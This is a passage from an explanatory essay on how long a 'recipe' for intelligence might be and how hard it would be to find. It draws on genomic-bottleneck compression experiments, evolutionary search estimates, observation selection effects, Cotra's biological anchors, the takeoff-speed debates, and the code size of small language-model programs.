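At 322-fold compression, the artificial genome consists of 1,973 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes if each takes 32 bits, compared with 2.5 megabytes for the large network. When the team shuffled the generated weights, the score fell to chance, so the small network had captured where each weight goes as well as the overall spread of values.

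The method also worked for behaviour. In the video game *BeamRider*, a network of 3.3 million parameters played its first game almost as well as a fully trained one, even when compressed about 3,500-fold. The main result for a simulated cheetah learning to run used only 4.9-fold compression, perhaps because a network that takes input from a few joints instead of thousands of pixels has less to compress. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled along on their heads or slid on their backs, which earned nearly as much reward as running. Cheetahs trained with the bottleneck ran normally. When the team raised the simulated gravity by half, these cheetahs adapted faster than those that started from uncompressed weights.

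These results show that a short set of instructions can specify a network with a huge number of weights. That helps the whole-genome argument, because critics sometimes treat the number of synapses as a measure of how much an engineer would have to specify. The best compression, 3,500-fold, is still far below the factor of 600,000 for the human brain, but larger networks could allow much higher compression, provided that useful wiring is regular enough. This is because the small network's minimum size depends on the length of the labels, and a label needs only one more binary digit each time the number of neurons doubles. On the other hand, artificial networks often contain many weights they don't need. Shuvaev and colleagues note that 90 per cent of weights can be deleted with little loss.

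The experiments mostly model the kind of ability a foal or a spider has at birth. We learn less from them about the ability to learn new things, which general intelligence requires. The compressed photograph network started ahead of an ordinary one but then learned no faster. A network with a genome for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than an untrained network. Transfer worked better from photographs to house numbers, where the compressed weights were as useful as the full set. Even there, the artificial genome supplied ready-made visual features, not a better way of learning.

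The method also works only by shortening a solution that training can already find, so it wouldn't help engineers who don't know how to build a chimpanzee. It differs from evolution too, because what the large network learns in one round goes straight into the genome for the next, and animals don't pass on their learning in this way.

Later work has extended the model. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome specifies probabilities for the weights instead of fixed values, which better reflects the role of chance in brain development. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied the bottleneck to recurrent networks, which feed some of their activity back in as input. The compressed networks did as well as directly trained ones on two tasks. In the directly trained networks, the weights within each module were less compressible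 for the easier task than for the harder one, so a trained network's complexity can be a poor guide to the difficulty of its task.

### Evolution's order and the engineers' order

Both the difference argument and the A-B-C-D objection suggest that D comes last, as it did in evolution. Animals could see, move and find food for hundreds of millions of years before any of them could do algebra.

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that this long history makes perception and movement look easier than they are. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it feels difficult only because it is too recent for us to have mastered it. Hallquist's readers similarly pointed out that recognising a face feels easy because a specialized region of the brain does it without conscious effort.

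Machines acquired many abilities in nearly the opposite order to evolution. They were calculating long before they could recognise a cat. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a person had to place its stones on the board. GPT-3 could already write stories and computer code when Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published *Why AI needs a genome*, in which the science writer Lina Zeldovich puts household robots at the level of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. A child can learn to load a dishwasher by watching its parents, but Zador told Zeldovich that such chores are harder for a robot than playing Go.

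This is a problem for Zador's plan as well as Deutsch's. In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. He also argued that a machine would have to follow the design principles of a brain to do what people do. He compared this to flight, where an aeroplane can outfly a bird but can't swoop silently from a tree to catch a mouse. Language models have since become far better than any four-year-old at writing and many kinds of reasoning, without first matching the abilities of a mouse. Engineers evidently don't have to finish A, B and C before they make progress on abilities that only people have.

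Deutsch could answer that playing chess and holding a conversation are not examples of D. A chess program can win by searching moves in a way no person could, so beating people at a task doesn't require the ability they use for it. Language models learned from text written by people who had A, B, C and D, so they may have learned some of the results of perception and movement from that text. If D is the creation of new explanations, as Deutsch believes, a machine could do well at these tasks without it.

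Machines became good at chess and language before they became dexterous, but this doesn't prove that dexterity needs a longer specification. A chess program doesn't need hands, and people have recorded far more sentences than finger movements. Robots may lack data and good hardware more than they lack ideas.

Copying from animals can still help. Nikhil Bhattasali, a student in Zador's laboratory, gave a simulated worm part of the wiring of *C. elegans*, about two dozen neurons, and it learned to swim much faster than without that wiring. He could do this because biologists had already mapped the worm's nervous system, but nobody has a comparable wiring diagram for a chimpanzee.

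What engineers still lack therefore depends on what they have already built, which is the $e$ in $K(h \mid e)$. When Deutsch wrote his essay in 2012, no program could hold a sensible conversation on almost any subject, and now many can. Engineers probably lack less than they did then, while the DNA difference between humans and chimpanzees has stayed the same.

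## Does a short recipe make intelligence easy to find?

A short recipe can still be very hard for engineers to find. A 128-bit encryption key takes up only 16 bytes, but someone guessing blindly needs about $2^{127}$ tries on average, or $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. If the attacker could change one bit at a time and see whether each change made the guess better or worse, 128 tries would always be enough to find the same key.

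Most searches get some guidance, but less than that. If the attacker learns something only when a whole block of $k$ bits is right, the search takes at most

$$\frac{128}{k}\,(2^k-1)$$

tries, because there are $128/k$ blocks, and each has $2^k$ possible settings, the last of which needs no test.

| Bits that must be right together | Tries needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 128 |
| 8 | 4,080 |
| 32 | 17 billion |
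| 64 | $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 128 | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |

Attackers have broken real password checks this way. Some programs checked a password one character at a time and stopped at the first mistake, so a slightly slower rejection meant that more characters were right.

Doubling the key's length only doubles the number of tries if the blocks stay the same size, but doubling the block size roughly squares the number of tries. So step 5 of the difference argument depends less on the recipe's length than on how many of its parts must be right together before any progress is detectable. Nobody knows that number for intelligence. The main evidence comes from evolution, the only search known to have produced human intelligence.

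### Baum's compact program

The computer scientist Eric Baum thinks the recipe is short but took an enormous amount of computation to find. In *What is Thought?* (2004), he compares the genome to compact source code and the brain to the program a computer runs. Like Zador, he thinks a short program has to capture general patterns, so it also copes with new situations.

Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's estimate that about $10^{35}$ creatures lived during the evolution that led to people. An exhaustive search tries every possible program in order of length, so before reaching 100-bit programs, it must try all $2^{99}$ programs of 99 bits, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$. (The quotation gives this number as $10^{33}$, which must be a slip.) If each creature were one guess, the search would only reach programs of about 116 bits. Baum puts the program in human DNA at about 80 million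 bits, so evolution can't have worked by exhaustive search.

Baum then imagines a method that finds the best program of $n$ bits after looking at only $n^4$ candidates. For 80 million bits, that is about $4 \times 10^{31}$ candidates, so $10^{35}$ creatures would be more than enough. But the result depends heavily on the exponent. With $n^5$, the search would need about $3 \times 10^{39}$ candidates, about 30,000 times the number of creatures. Baum chose the fourth power as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real exponent.

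Evolution mostly works by hill climbing: it makes a small change to something that already works and keeps the change if the result is better. Because everything else stays the same, any improvement must come from that change. Baum thinks evolution also became better at searching. For example, the fly gene *ey* triggers the growth of an eye, so a mutation that switches it on elsewhere in the body produces a whole eye there. Once genes like this exist, random mutations can produce meaningful changes, such as longer legs or a larger brain.

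Chaitin (2010), in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, calculated how much such powerful mutations could help in a toy world. His organisms are programs that each compute a whole number, and the larger the number, the fitter the organism. A mutation is any program that takes the old organism as its input and prints a new one. A mutation that is $n$ bits long turns up with probability $2^{-n}$, so the chance of turning organism $a$ into organism $h$ in a single step is about

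$$2^{-K(h\mid a)}$$

This is the same conditional description length that the difference argument limits. In Chaitin's model, a small difference is easier to find than a large one, but the number of tries needed for a single jump grows exponentially with the size of the difference. A 24-bit difference takes about 17 million tries, while a one-kilobyte difference takes more than $10^{2400}$.

Searching in small steps takes far fewer tries than exhaustive search. In Chaitin's proof, each useful mutation corrects one more binary digit of a certain number. The instruction "correct digit $k$" takes roughly $\log_2 k$ bits to write, so chance produces it about once in $k$ tries. Correcting the first $N$ digits in order therefore takes roughly $1+2+\dots+N$ tries, or about $N^2/2$. For 100 digits, that is about 5,000 tries, compared with about $10^{30}$ for exhaustive search and about 100 if Chaitin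 picks the mutations himself. In *The SuperScott and Morgan Freeman FAQ*, Aaronson likewise ranks local search as slower than intelligent design but much faster than brute force.

Chaitin's result relies on perfect feedback. Comparing two organisms requires knowing whether a mutated program will ever finish running, and no program can determine that in every case, so Chaitin assumes an "oracle" that supplies the answer. Engineers have no oracle for intelligence, and testing a candidate may mean training it for months.

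Searchers can't use shortness as the test of intelligence. In *What Is Thought?*, a critical review of Baum's book, Laakso points out that WinZip compresses files without understanding them, and asks why a program that compressed more things better would be any different. Baum could reply that his program also has to behave effectively in the world. That is a fair reply, but it means searchers have to test behaviour, which takes much more work than measuring a file's length.

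The physicist Steve Hsu was pessimistic about AI after reading Baum. In *Eric Baum*, Hsu (2009) complains that most estimates of the computing power AI needs include what it takes to run a brain but not what it took to evolve one. He adds that a useful program has to be fast as well as short, which makes the search harder because fewer programs qualify. Hsu guessed that the best hope was to copy the brain as far as possible, since evolution had already done the search.

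Baum thinks nearly all of the $10^{35}$ trials went into things that apes also have. He attributes the difference between human and ape minds largely to culture, which language allowed people to accumulate. In the A-B-C-D example, D may hardly have needed a search of its own after the enormous search for A, B and C.

### Six million years

The time since the split from chimpanzees supports Baum on this point. A breeding population of 10,000 would have had about 2.4 billion births in six million years. That is one birth for every $4 \times 10^{25}$ of Baum's creatures, and that many blind guesses could find only about 31 bits. We should also count the ape populations that had just as long and did not become human, because they were part of the search too. But even with a hundred of them, the total would still be tiny compared with Baum's, so the last step from apes to humans seems to have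 needed little search.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much ability a mind gains from improvements such as a larger brain or a better algorithm. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so selection should keep enlarging it only while the benefit to survival and reproduction outweighs the extra energy used. Hominid brains kept growing, so Yudkowsky inferred that each increase in size had been bringing a larger benefit, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving too. If AI is similar, a small improvement in design might suddenly produce a much more capable machine.

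Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered this kind of argument in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, partly building on older arguments by Robin Hanson, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that evolution had selected chimpanzees mainly for things other than science or technology, with only some overlap. Chimpanzees are bad at engineering because their ancestors did not survive by doing it, so we should not be surprised if a simple change would make them much better at it. AI companies select for usefulness from the start, so he expects their progress to be smoother. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, replied similarly in a 2018 review that humans are not obviously so far ahead in what evolution had been selecting for, which was living and reproducing in the short term.

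Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the dispute in a written exchange. A passage they discuss from Christiano's post limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Let $q$ be the probability of his story about selection if intelligence is like other technologies. The story predicts a sudden leap, so the leap had at least that probability even if nothing about intelligence is special. By Bayes' rule, the leap can then favour the view that intelligence is special by a factor of at most

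$$\frac{P(\text{leap}\mid\text{special})}{P(\text{leap}\mid\text{ordinary})}\le\frac{1}{q}$$

For instance, if his story had a one-in-three chance of being true, the human leap should at most triple our odds that intelligence is special.

Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said Christiano had shown that AI might develop differently, but not how ability would grow with each improvement in design. Yudkowsky thinks we know something more specific, which is that natural selection added a fairly small number of genes to an animal that was good at a chimpanzee's tasks and produced one that could also build nuclear power stations. He concludes that small changes in design can have very wide effects. He also rejects the idea that 95 per cent of the technology should give at least 10 per cent of the results, because chimpanzees don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

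This dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano is mainly about how suddenly AI will improve. They are much closer than they seem on how much search it takes to find intelligence. Both think that a fairly simple change to a chimpanzee's brain was enough, so both can accept that the last step took little search once the rest was in place. If Christiano is right, someone looking for that step might have needed even less search than evolution did, because six million years of selection mostly favored other things.

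In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that an animal could so easily have acquired human-like culture. He considers three reasons why no other species has much of it, and estimates how likely each is to be the main one. He gives 40 per cent to culture being of little use until a species is nearly human in other ways, 45 per cent to individuals gaining too little from sharing knowledge for selection to favour it, and 15 per cent to the skills involved being complicated. The second reason is closest to Christiano's view.

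Ngo supports the first reason with experiments by Lewis and Laland, which suggest that slightly more accurate copying makes culture much more useful. But a commenter on his post pointed out that some skills are much easier to copy than others. A species might be able to pass on fishing long before it could pass on house-building, so the number of skills a group can keep might still grow gradually.

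Another commenter, Rohin Shah, compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra. The student learns it quickly because physics requires so much mathematics, so a graph of their algebra skill shows a sudden jump. The jump appears because the student wasn't trying to learn algebra before, not because algebra is a strange subject. Ngo proposes testing the two views by breeding monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation and seeing whether they improve steadily. Nobody can run this experiment, but he leans slightly towards expecting a jump even with that selection.

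The leap might also be no evidence about the search for a brain design. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the leap had a cause that AI training lacks. An animal learns throughout its life, but evolution takes only one step per generation, and nearly everything the animal has learned is lost when it dies. Once people could pass on their knowledge, their abilities were bound to rise sharply, even if their brains hardly changed. AI developers do not throw away billions of steps of learning each time they change a program slightly. If Pope is right, the short time still shows that the last genetic step took evolution little search, but much of the leap came from sharing knowledge across generations.

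### Searches that nobody survived to describe

All of these estimates are based on evolution on Earth, which did produce intelligence. Suppose life appears on a huge number of planets and nearly always stops at something like an ape or a worm. The inhabitants of the rare exception would still see a history that led to intelligence, because the other planets have nobody to look back. Scientists call this an observation selection effect. The estimates could therefore understate how much searching it takes to find intelligence, because they leave out the attempts that failed.

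In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom compare two extremes. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life reach it. In the other, reaching it takes so much luck that only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life does. They ask whether we can infer from our own existence which extreme is closer to the truth.

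The answer depends on an unsettled question about probability, which they explain with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person has a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. With heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and with tails only one person in a hundred is. Seeing that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, which gives it a probability of 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour possibilities in which more people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. The room number then cancels that out exactly, so heads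 and tails are equally likely.

Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that people evolved is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because all intelligent species come from planets where it did, however rare those planets are. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence favours easy evolution by a factor of up to $10^{1000}$, because there would be that many times more planets with people like us if evolving intelligence were easy. A factor that large would outweigh any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little. The self-indication assumption would also make us certain that the universe has infinitely many observers like us, as long as we gave that idea any chance beforehand. This is a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption.

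Abilities that evolved outside the human line provide some evidence about how easy intelligence is to find. Intelligent observers must find every necessary step in their own ancestry, however unlikely it was, but nothing guarantees that they will find the same steps in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and resembled a tiny worm, so octopuses evolved their large nervous systems, good memories and tool use separately from us. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. If these abilities needed extraordinary luck, we would not expect them to have appeared several times on one planet.

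This evidence doesn't rule out that human intelligence needed luck, either early or late in its evolution. All these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and perhaps nerve cells were the improbable part. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages but always use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. In slides, Shulman adds that the ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, or that the hard step may lie between a crow or a chimpanzee and a human. No other species has made that last step independently, but this isn't strong evidence that the step is hard, because the first species to make it can prevent others from following. People now occupy the niche, and all other hominids are extinct.

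Timing gives evidence about the last step too. The physicist Brandon Carter called a step hard if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where several hard steps all happen in time, they tend to be spaced fairly evenly over the habitable period, even if some are far harder than others. Hanson compared this to a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. If we hear only about the burglars who succeed, a lock that usually takes 100 hours seems to take about as long as one that usually takes ten, because all five locks had to be opened within the hour.

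If there are $n$ hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish within a fraction $f$ of the habitable period is $f^n$. Earth has been habitable for roughly 4.4 billion years out of about 5.5 billion. With seven hard steps, only $(4.4/5.5)^7$, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did, so there are unlikely to be many more than seven. Carter also argued that intelligence can't be very easy to evolve, since it would then probably have appeared on Earth much sooner.

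Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has probably occurred since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. For example, if human intelligence was the last of seven hard steps, the other six should be scattered over about four billion years. The chance that any of those six occurred in the six million years since that ancestor is roughly 6 × 6/4,000, or 0.9 per cent.

Even one hard step would make D extremely hard to find. But a hard step would probably have taken much longer than this one did. If it could begin only once apes existed, and Earth had about another billion habitable years, it was roughly equally likely to happen at any time in that billion years. Apes have existed for about 25 million years, so there was only about a 2.5 per cent chance that it would happen this soon. This is evidence against a hard last step, unless the step could also have started from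 a monkey or a crow, because then the wait was longer than 25 million years.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observation selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still uses their analysis to identify which facts about evolution are unbiased. But Shulman and Bostrom also say that a step can be easy for evolution and still hard for engineers, and that optimism about engineers needs separate evidence. Evolution could test every small change on a living animal in a real environment. An engineer without an artificial ape can't test changes this way, so the evidence that D was easy for evolution helps only someone who already has A, B and C.

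### Turning evolution into a budget

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the whole search on a computer. They left out most of the $10^{35}$ creatures, since bacteria have no brains and engineers can power a computer without recreating metabolism. They counted about $10^{19}$ insects, gave each one as many neurons as a fruit fly, and added a margin for other animals, for a total of $10^{25}$ neurons alive at any time. Simulating a billion years of their activity within one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ arithmetic operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron has to be. (Their figures for operations per neuron imply $10^{34}$ at the lower end.) The fastest supercomputer of the time reached $10^{16}$.

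A deliberate search could avoid much of this waste. Evolution also selected for immune systems and kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. An engineer could reward intelligence alone and use increasingly difficult tests. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, where each order is a factor of ten. That range is too wide for engineers to judge whether such a search is feasible.

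In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used similar figures to forecast when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made several estimates of the computation needed to train such a system, each based on a different biological quantity, or "anchor". Her evolution anchor assumes that training takes as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past performed. She put their combined activity at about $10^{25}$ operations per second for about a billion years, or roughly $10^{41}$ operations in total. A year of computing at the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range gives about the same total.

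Her genome anchor turns the whole-genome argument into a search cost. It assumes a neural network with about as many learned parameters as the human genome has bytes, 750 million. The network runs at about the speed of a brain, but learns how well it has done only after years of experience, much as a genome's success depends on how a whole life turns out. Suppose it needs one such result per parameter, each result takes four years, and it performs $10^{16}$ operations per second. Then

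$$7.5\times10^{8}\times1.3\times10^{8}\text{ seconds}\times10^{16}\approx10^{33}$$

operations. (Cotra's own calculation is more elaborate, but her central estimate was also about $10^{33}$.) This is a hundred-millionth of the evolution anchor.

Most of the gap comes from assuming that the search gets feedback on small changes. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which calculates for every parameter whether raising or lowering it slightly would improve the result. This is close to breaking a key with feedback on every bit, so the computation needed grows in proportion to the length rather than exponentially. If some part of intelligence requires many changes that bring no benefit until all of them are in place, the genome anchor could be far too low. A 750-megabyte recipe would then be hard to find despite being short, just as a 16-byte key is hard to guess blindly.

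Cotra gave each of these two anchors a weight of 10 per cent. She gave most of the remaining weight to estimates based on brain size and how long different tasks take to learn. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, she also adjusted her approaches by factors of about 10 to 1,000, because biological systems are generally more efficient than machines. Her overall median estimate was about 2050.

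Critics of the evolution anchor mostly asked what it had left out. Animals learn from their surroundings, so repeating evolution might require simulating those too. The critics' estimates for simulating the whole Earth range from about $10^{45}$ operations, for a simulation based on heat and energy, to $10^{60}$, for one that follows every molecule. But evolving a mind surely doesn't require simulating every molecule. A passage in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that simulating the surroundings may add little computation, because running a video game takes about as much computation as running a program that plays it.

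Observer selection makes $10^{41}$ a doubtful upper limit too. If intelligence usually fails to evolve, someone repeating Earth's history would probably have to do so more than once to get an intelligent species. One attempt to correct for this raises the estimate by as much as six orders of magnitude, to $10^{47}$. Other critics wanted to give the anchor less weight because engineers have much more efficient methods than natural selection. Yudkowsky thought all such anchors should be discarded, since evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is very weak evidence of the amount the other needs.

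He is right that the totals are poor predictions, but they can still show which part of the search took the most computation. If each of the 2.4 billion people and ancestors born since the split lived for 30 years, and a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, all their brains together performed about $2 \times 10^{33}$ operations. That is one part in 40 million of the evolution anchor. On this measure, evolution had done nearly all of the search's computation before the human lineage began. To repeat only the part after the split, an engineer would need a program that already works as well as an ape's brain.

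Cotra has since brought her forecast forward, mostly because of developments in AI. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because deep learning had kept improving as programs grew, and partly because she had lowered her threshold for what AI would need to do, since automating AI research might be enough to transform the world. In a November 2023 discussion, she expected AI to be able to do 99 per cent of remote jobs in about 13 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then working at OpenAI, said four years, and Ege Erdil, one of the evolution anchor's critics, said 40. All three knew the same facts about evolution, and disagreed mainly about how much existing AI systems still lacked.

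## What do the AI systems built so far show about the length of the recipe?

AI systems give more direct evidence than genomes about the length of the recipe, because programmers write the recipes for AI systems and nobody can yet read the recipe in a genome. The length of a working program is an upper limit on the description length of whatever the program does. But most of the information in a modern AI system is in the learned parameters and training data, not the program, and people disagree about whether the parameters and data belong to the recipe.

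### Code, parameters and data

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that comes next had probability $p$, the penalty is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probability of one in eight gives a penalty of three bits. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent after each batch of text to reduce the average penalty.

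Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, has spent years making this program shorter. His nanoGPT has about 600 lines of Python (Willison, *nanoGPT*, 2023). By 2026 he had written a complete version in 200 lines, which load the documents, split them into tokens, calculate the gradients, define a network like that of GPT-2 (a 2019 language model), train it and generate new text (Karpathy, *microgpt*). *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes his comment at the top of the file: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency."

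microgpt uses only Python itself and none of the large machine-learning libraries, which partly answers Menezes's objection that a few lines of Python rely on decades of other programmers' work. But the model it trains has about 4,000 parameters, learns from a list of first names and can only generate more names. A useful assistant also needs code for graphics processors, training on conversations and some way for people to talk to it.

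Willison (2025) describes Karpathy's nanochat as a full ChatGPT-style system in about 8,000 lines of code, which can train a conversational model in four hours on rented processors for about $100. The code is about 334,000 characters, or a third of a megabyte. The $100 model has 561 million parameters, which take up about 1.1 gigabytes at two bytes each. At roughly 20 tokens per parameter, it trains on about 11 billion tokens, or some 50 gigabytes of text. The parameters therefore take up over 3,000 times as much space as the code, and the training text about 150,000 times as much.

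Such models are not very capable. One solved 7.6 per cent of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems and scored 32 per cent on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25 per cent.

Better models are much larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which take up roughly a terabyte at one byte each. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens of text. It hasn't published that text, but the first release of FineWeb, Hugging Face's public collection of web pages, had about as many tokens and took up 44 terabytes.

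| | nanochat's $100 model | Kimi K2 | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.33 megabytes of code | training code unpublished | at most 750 megabytes of DNA |
| Adjustable connections | 561 million parameters | about 1 trillion parameters | about 100 trillion synapses |
| Language to learn from | about 8 billion words | about 12 trillion words | perhaps 100 million words by age 13 |

The table's columns are less comparable than they look. DNA also has to build the rest of the body, and it gives a newborn useful wiring and drives such as hunger, while nanochat's network starts with random numbers. So some of what a language model learns from text serves the same purpose as wiring that people inherit. A synapse is also more complicated than a parameter, with its own chemistry, and Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for any one token.

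Childhood is the hardest to compare. Kimi K2 trained on over 100,000 times as many words as a child hears, but children also take in data by seeing. The two optic nerves together have about two million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte per second, a four-year-old has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes, more than twice the size of FineWeb. Most of that is repetition, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children clearly need far less language than language models do, but they may not need less data overall.

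### Which of these is the recipe?

Let $D$ be the training data and $\theta$ the learned parameters. The seed is a short number that fixes all the random choices made during training. Anyone who has the data, the code and the seed can repeat the training and get the same parameters (apart from rounding differences between machines), so

$$K(\theta \mid D) \le |\text{code}| + |\text{seed}| + c$$

Here $c$ again covers a few instructions for putting the parts together. A network with a terabyte of parameters may therefore have a recipe of well under a megabyte for someone who already has the text. Without the text, the best upper limit we have on $K(\theta)$ is about a terabyte, the size of the parameters themselves.

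Engineers already have the training text, so it is part of $e$, the things they know or possess. For their purposes, it seems fair to call the recipe short. But those 15 trillion tokens exist only because intelligent people wrote them. A short program that turns human writing into a capable machine is therefore weaker evidence about intelligence in general than a short program that works without help from people.

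### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with the rules of Go and learned by playing only against itself. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, had trained first on games between human experts.

It has one neural network, which looks at a position and gives each possible move $a$ a probability $p_a$. The network also outputs $v$, a prediction of who will win. A search then uses these numbers to look several moves ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network alone would have chosen. When the game ends, training adjusts the network to reduce

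$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $z$ is the actual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss) and $\pi_a$ is the share of the search that went to move $a$. (The full formula also has a small term that discourages very large parameters.) The network thus learns to predict both the winner and the search's choices. A better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

Because the program produced its own data, $D$ drops out of the description length:

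$$K(\theta) \le |\text{code}| + |\text{rules}| + |\text{seed}| + c$$

This is the cleanest known case of a short recipe producing more than human skill. It also covers only one board game.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of a long argument with Hanson. Yudkowsky thought that humans had gained a better mental architecture than chimpanzees, and that a better architecture could also make an AI suddenly much more capable. Hanson thought the human gain came from culture and could happen only once. He expected AI to depend on a lot of specialised knowledge and on parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and became stronger than any person after three days of playing itself. Yudkowsky admitted that it lacked whatever makes human intelligence general.

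Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and the details matter more than the architecture. He said the best evidence would be the actual complexity of systems with broad abilities. One of his readers added that training data must count toward a system's complexity, since otherwise we could call any interpreter the program and treat the real program as its data. On that view, data from self-play adds the least complexity, because people don't have to supply any knowledge to produce it.

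Christiano's post that week, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), was about whether a similar kind of training could keep powerful AI safe, so he wasn't really taking part in the dispute. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. He thinks Go programs improved so fast partly because few people had invested much in them, and he expects smaller jumps in fields where many companies compete.

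A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that AlphaGo Zero's method would work for chess without changes. Within two months, DeepMind showed that it did by beating Stockfish, a leading chess program, after at most a day's training. The commenter then estimated that DeepMind's hardware performed about 5,000 times as many operations as Stockfish's, and that Stockfish might have gained as much from that hardware as the neural network had. So the recipe works for more than one game, but some of its strength came from the hardware.

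The other check compares how much data people and AI systems learn from. Someone who plays two games of Go a day for 60 years plays about 44,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played about five million. Other commenters objected that people also learn by solving Go problems and discussing each other's games, so counting only games played makes people look more efficient than they are.

Go may be unusually well suited to short recipes. Its rules fit on a page and determine exactly who has won, so a program can generate as much feedback as it needs. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can work out facts about China by thinking hard in another country. Most of what any general AI knows would have to come from what other people have written or said.

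### Computation, data and algorithms

Language models have the broad abilities Hanson asked for, and their code turned out to be short. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the predictions both made between 2008 and 2013, still finds that Hanson did better than Yudkowsky on where progress would come from. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter much more than computing power. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person. He also thought that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees was "almost certainly algorithmic", despite their different brain sizes.

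The review dates modern deep learning from AlexNet, a 2012 program for recognising images, and credits the program's success mainly to running an old method on graphics processors. From 2012 to 2020, the computation researchers used for training doubled about every six months. Those 16 doublings multiplied it by about 65,000.

Better algorithms mattered too. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though they attributed more of the overall improvement to increased computation. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, tried to trace the reduction in required computation to particular inventions. Most of the reduction they could explain came from replacing an older kind of network with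 the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so it would have helped much less on a small computer.

OpenAI spent about $50,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026, a model with the same ability cost $73 to train, according to the project notes for *nanochat*. This almost 700-fold drop combines the effects of cheaper hardware, better code and better text. Nobody has an equally simple figure for the effect of more data, because larger models are usually also trained on more text and with more computation.

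This pattern fits the padlock example better than the tax program example. The design takes few lines to write down, and a machine does the most demanding part, the search for good parameters. Researchers also needed decades to find the design, which could not have been predicted from its length.

### The fate of the predictions

Nielsen predicted that nobody would ever find a program of a thousand lines or fewer that implements AI, by which he meant a machine that matches or exceeds human thinking. He also predicted that nobody would find an easily described neural network that does so. microgpt has 200 lines, but it only generates made-up names.

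In principle, someone could feed the same 200 lines far more text and enlarge the network until it was as big as Kimi K2. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, so Kimi K2 needed about $6 \times 32\text{ billion} \times 15.5\text{ trillion}$, or $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A program in plain Python might manage a million per second, which would take almost 100 billion years. "Just efficiency" is correct if we measure description length, which ignores running time, but an engineer could not build Kimi K2 without that efficiency.

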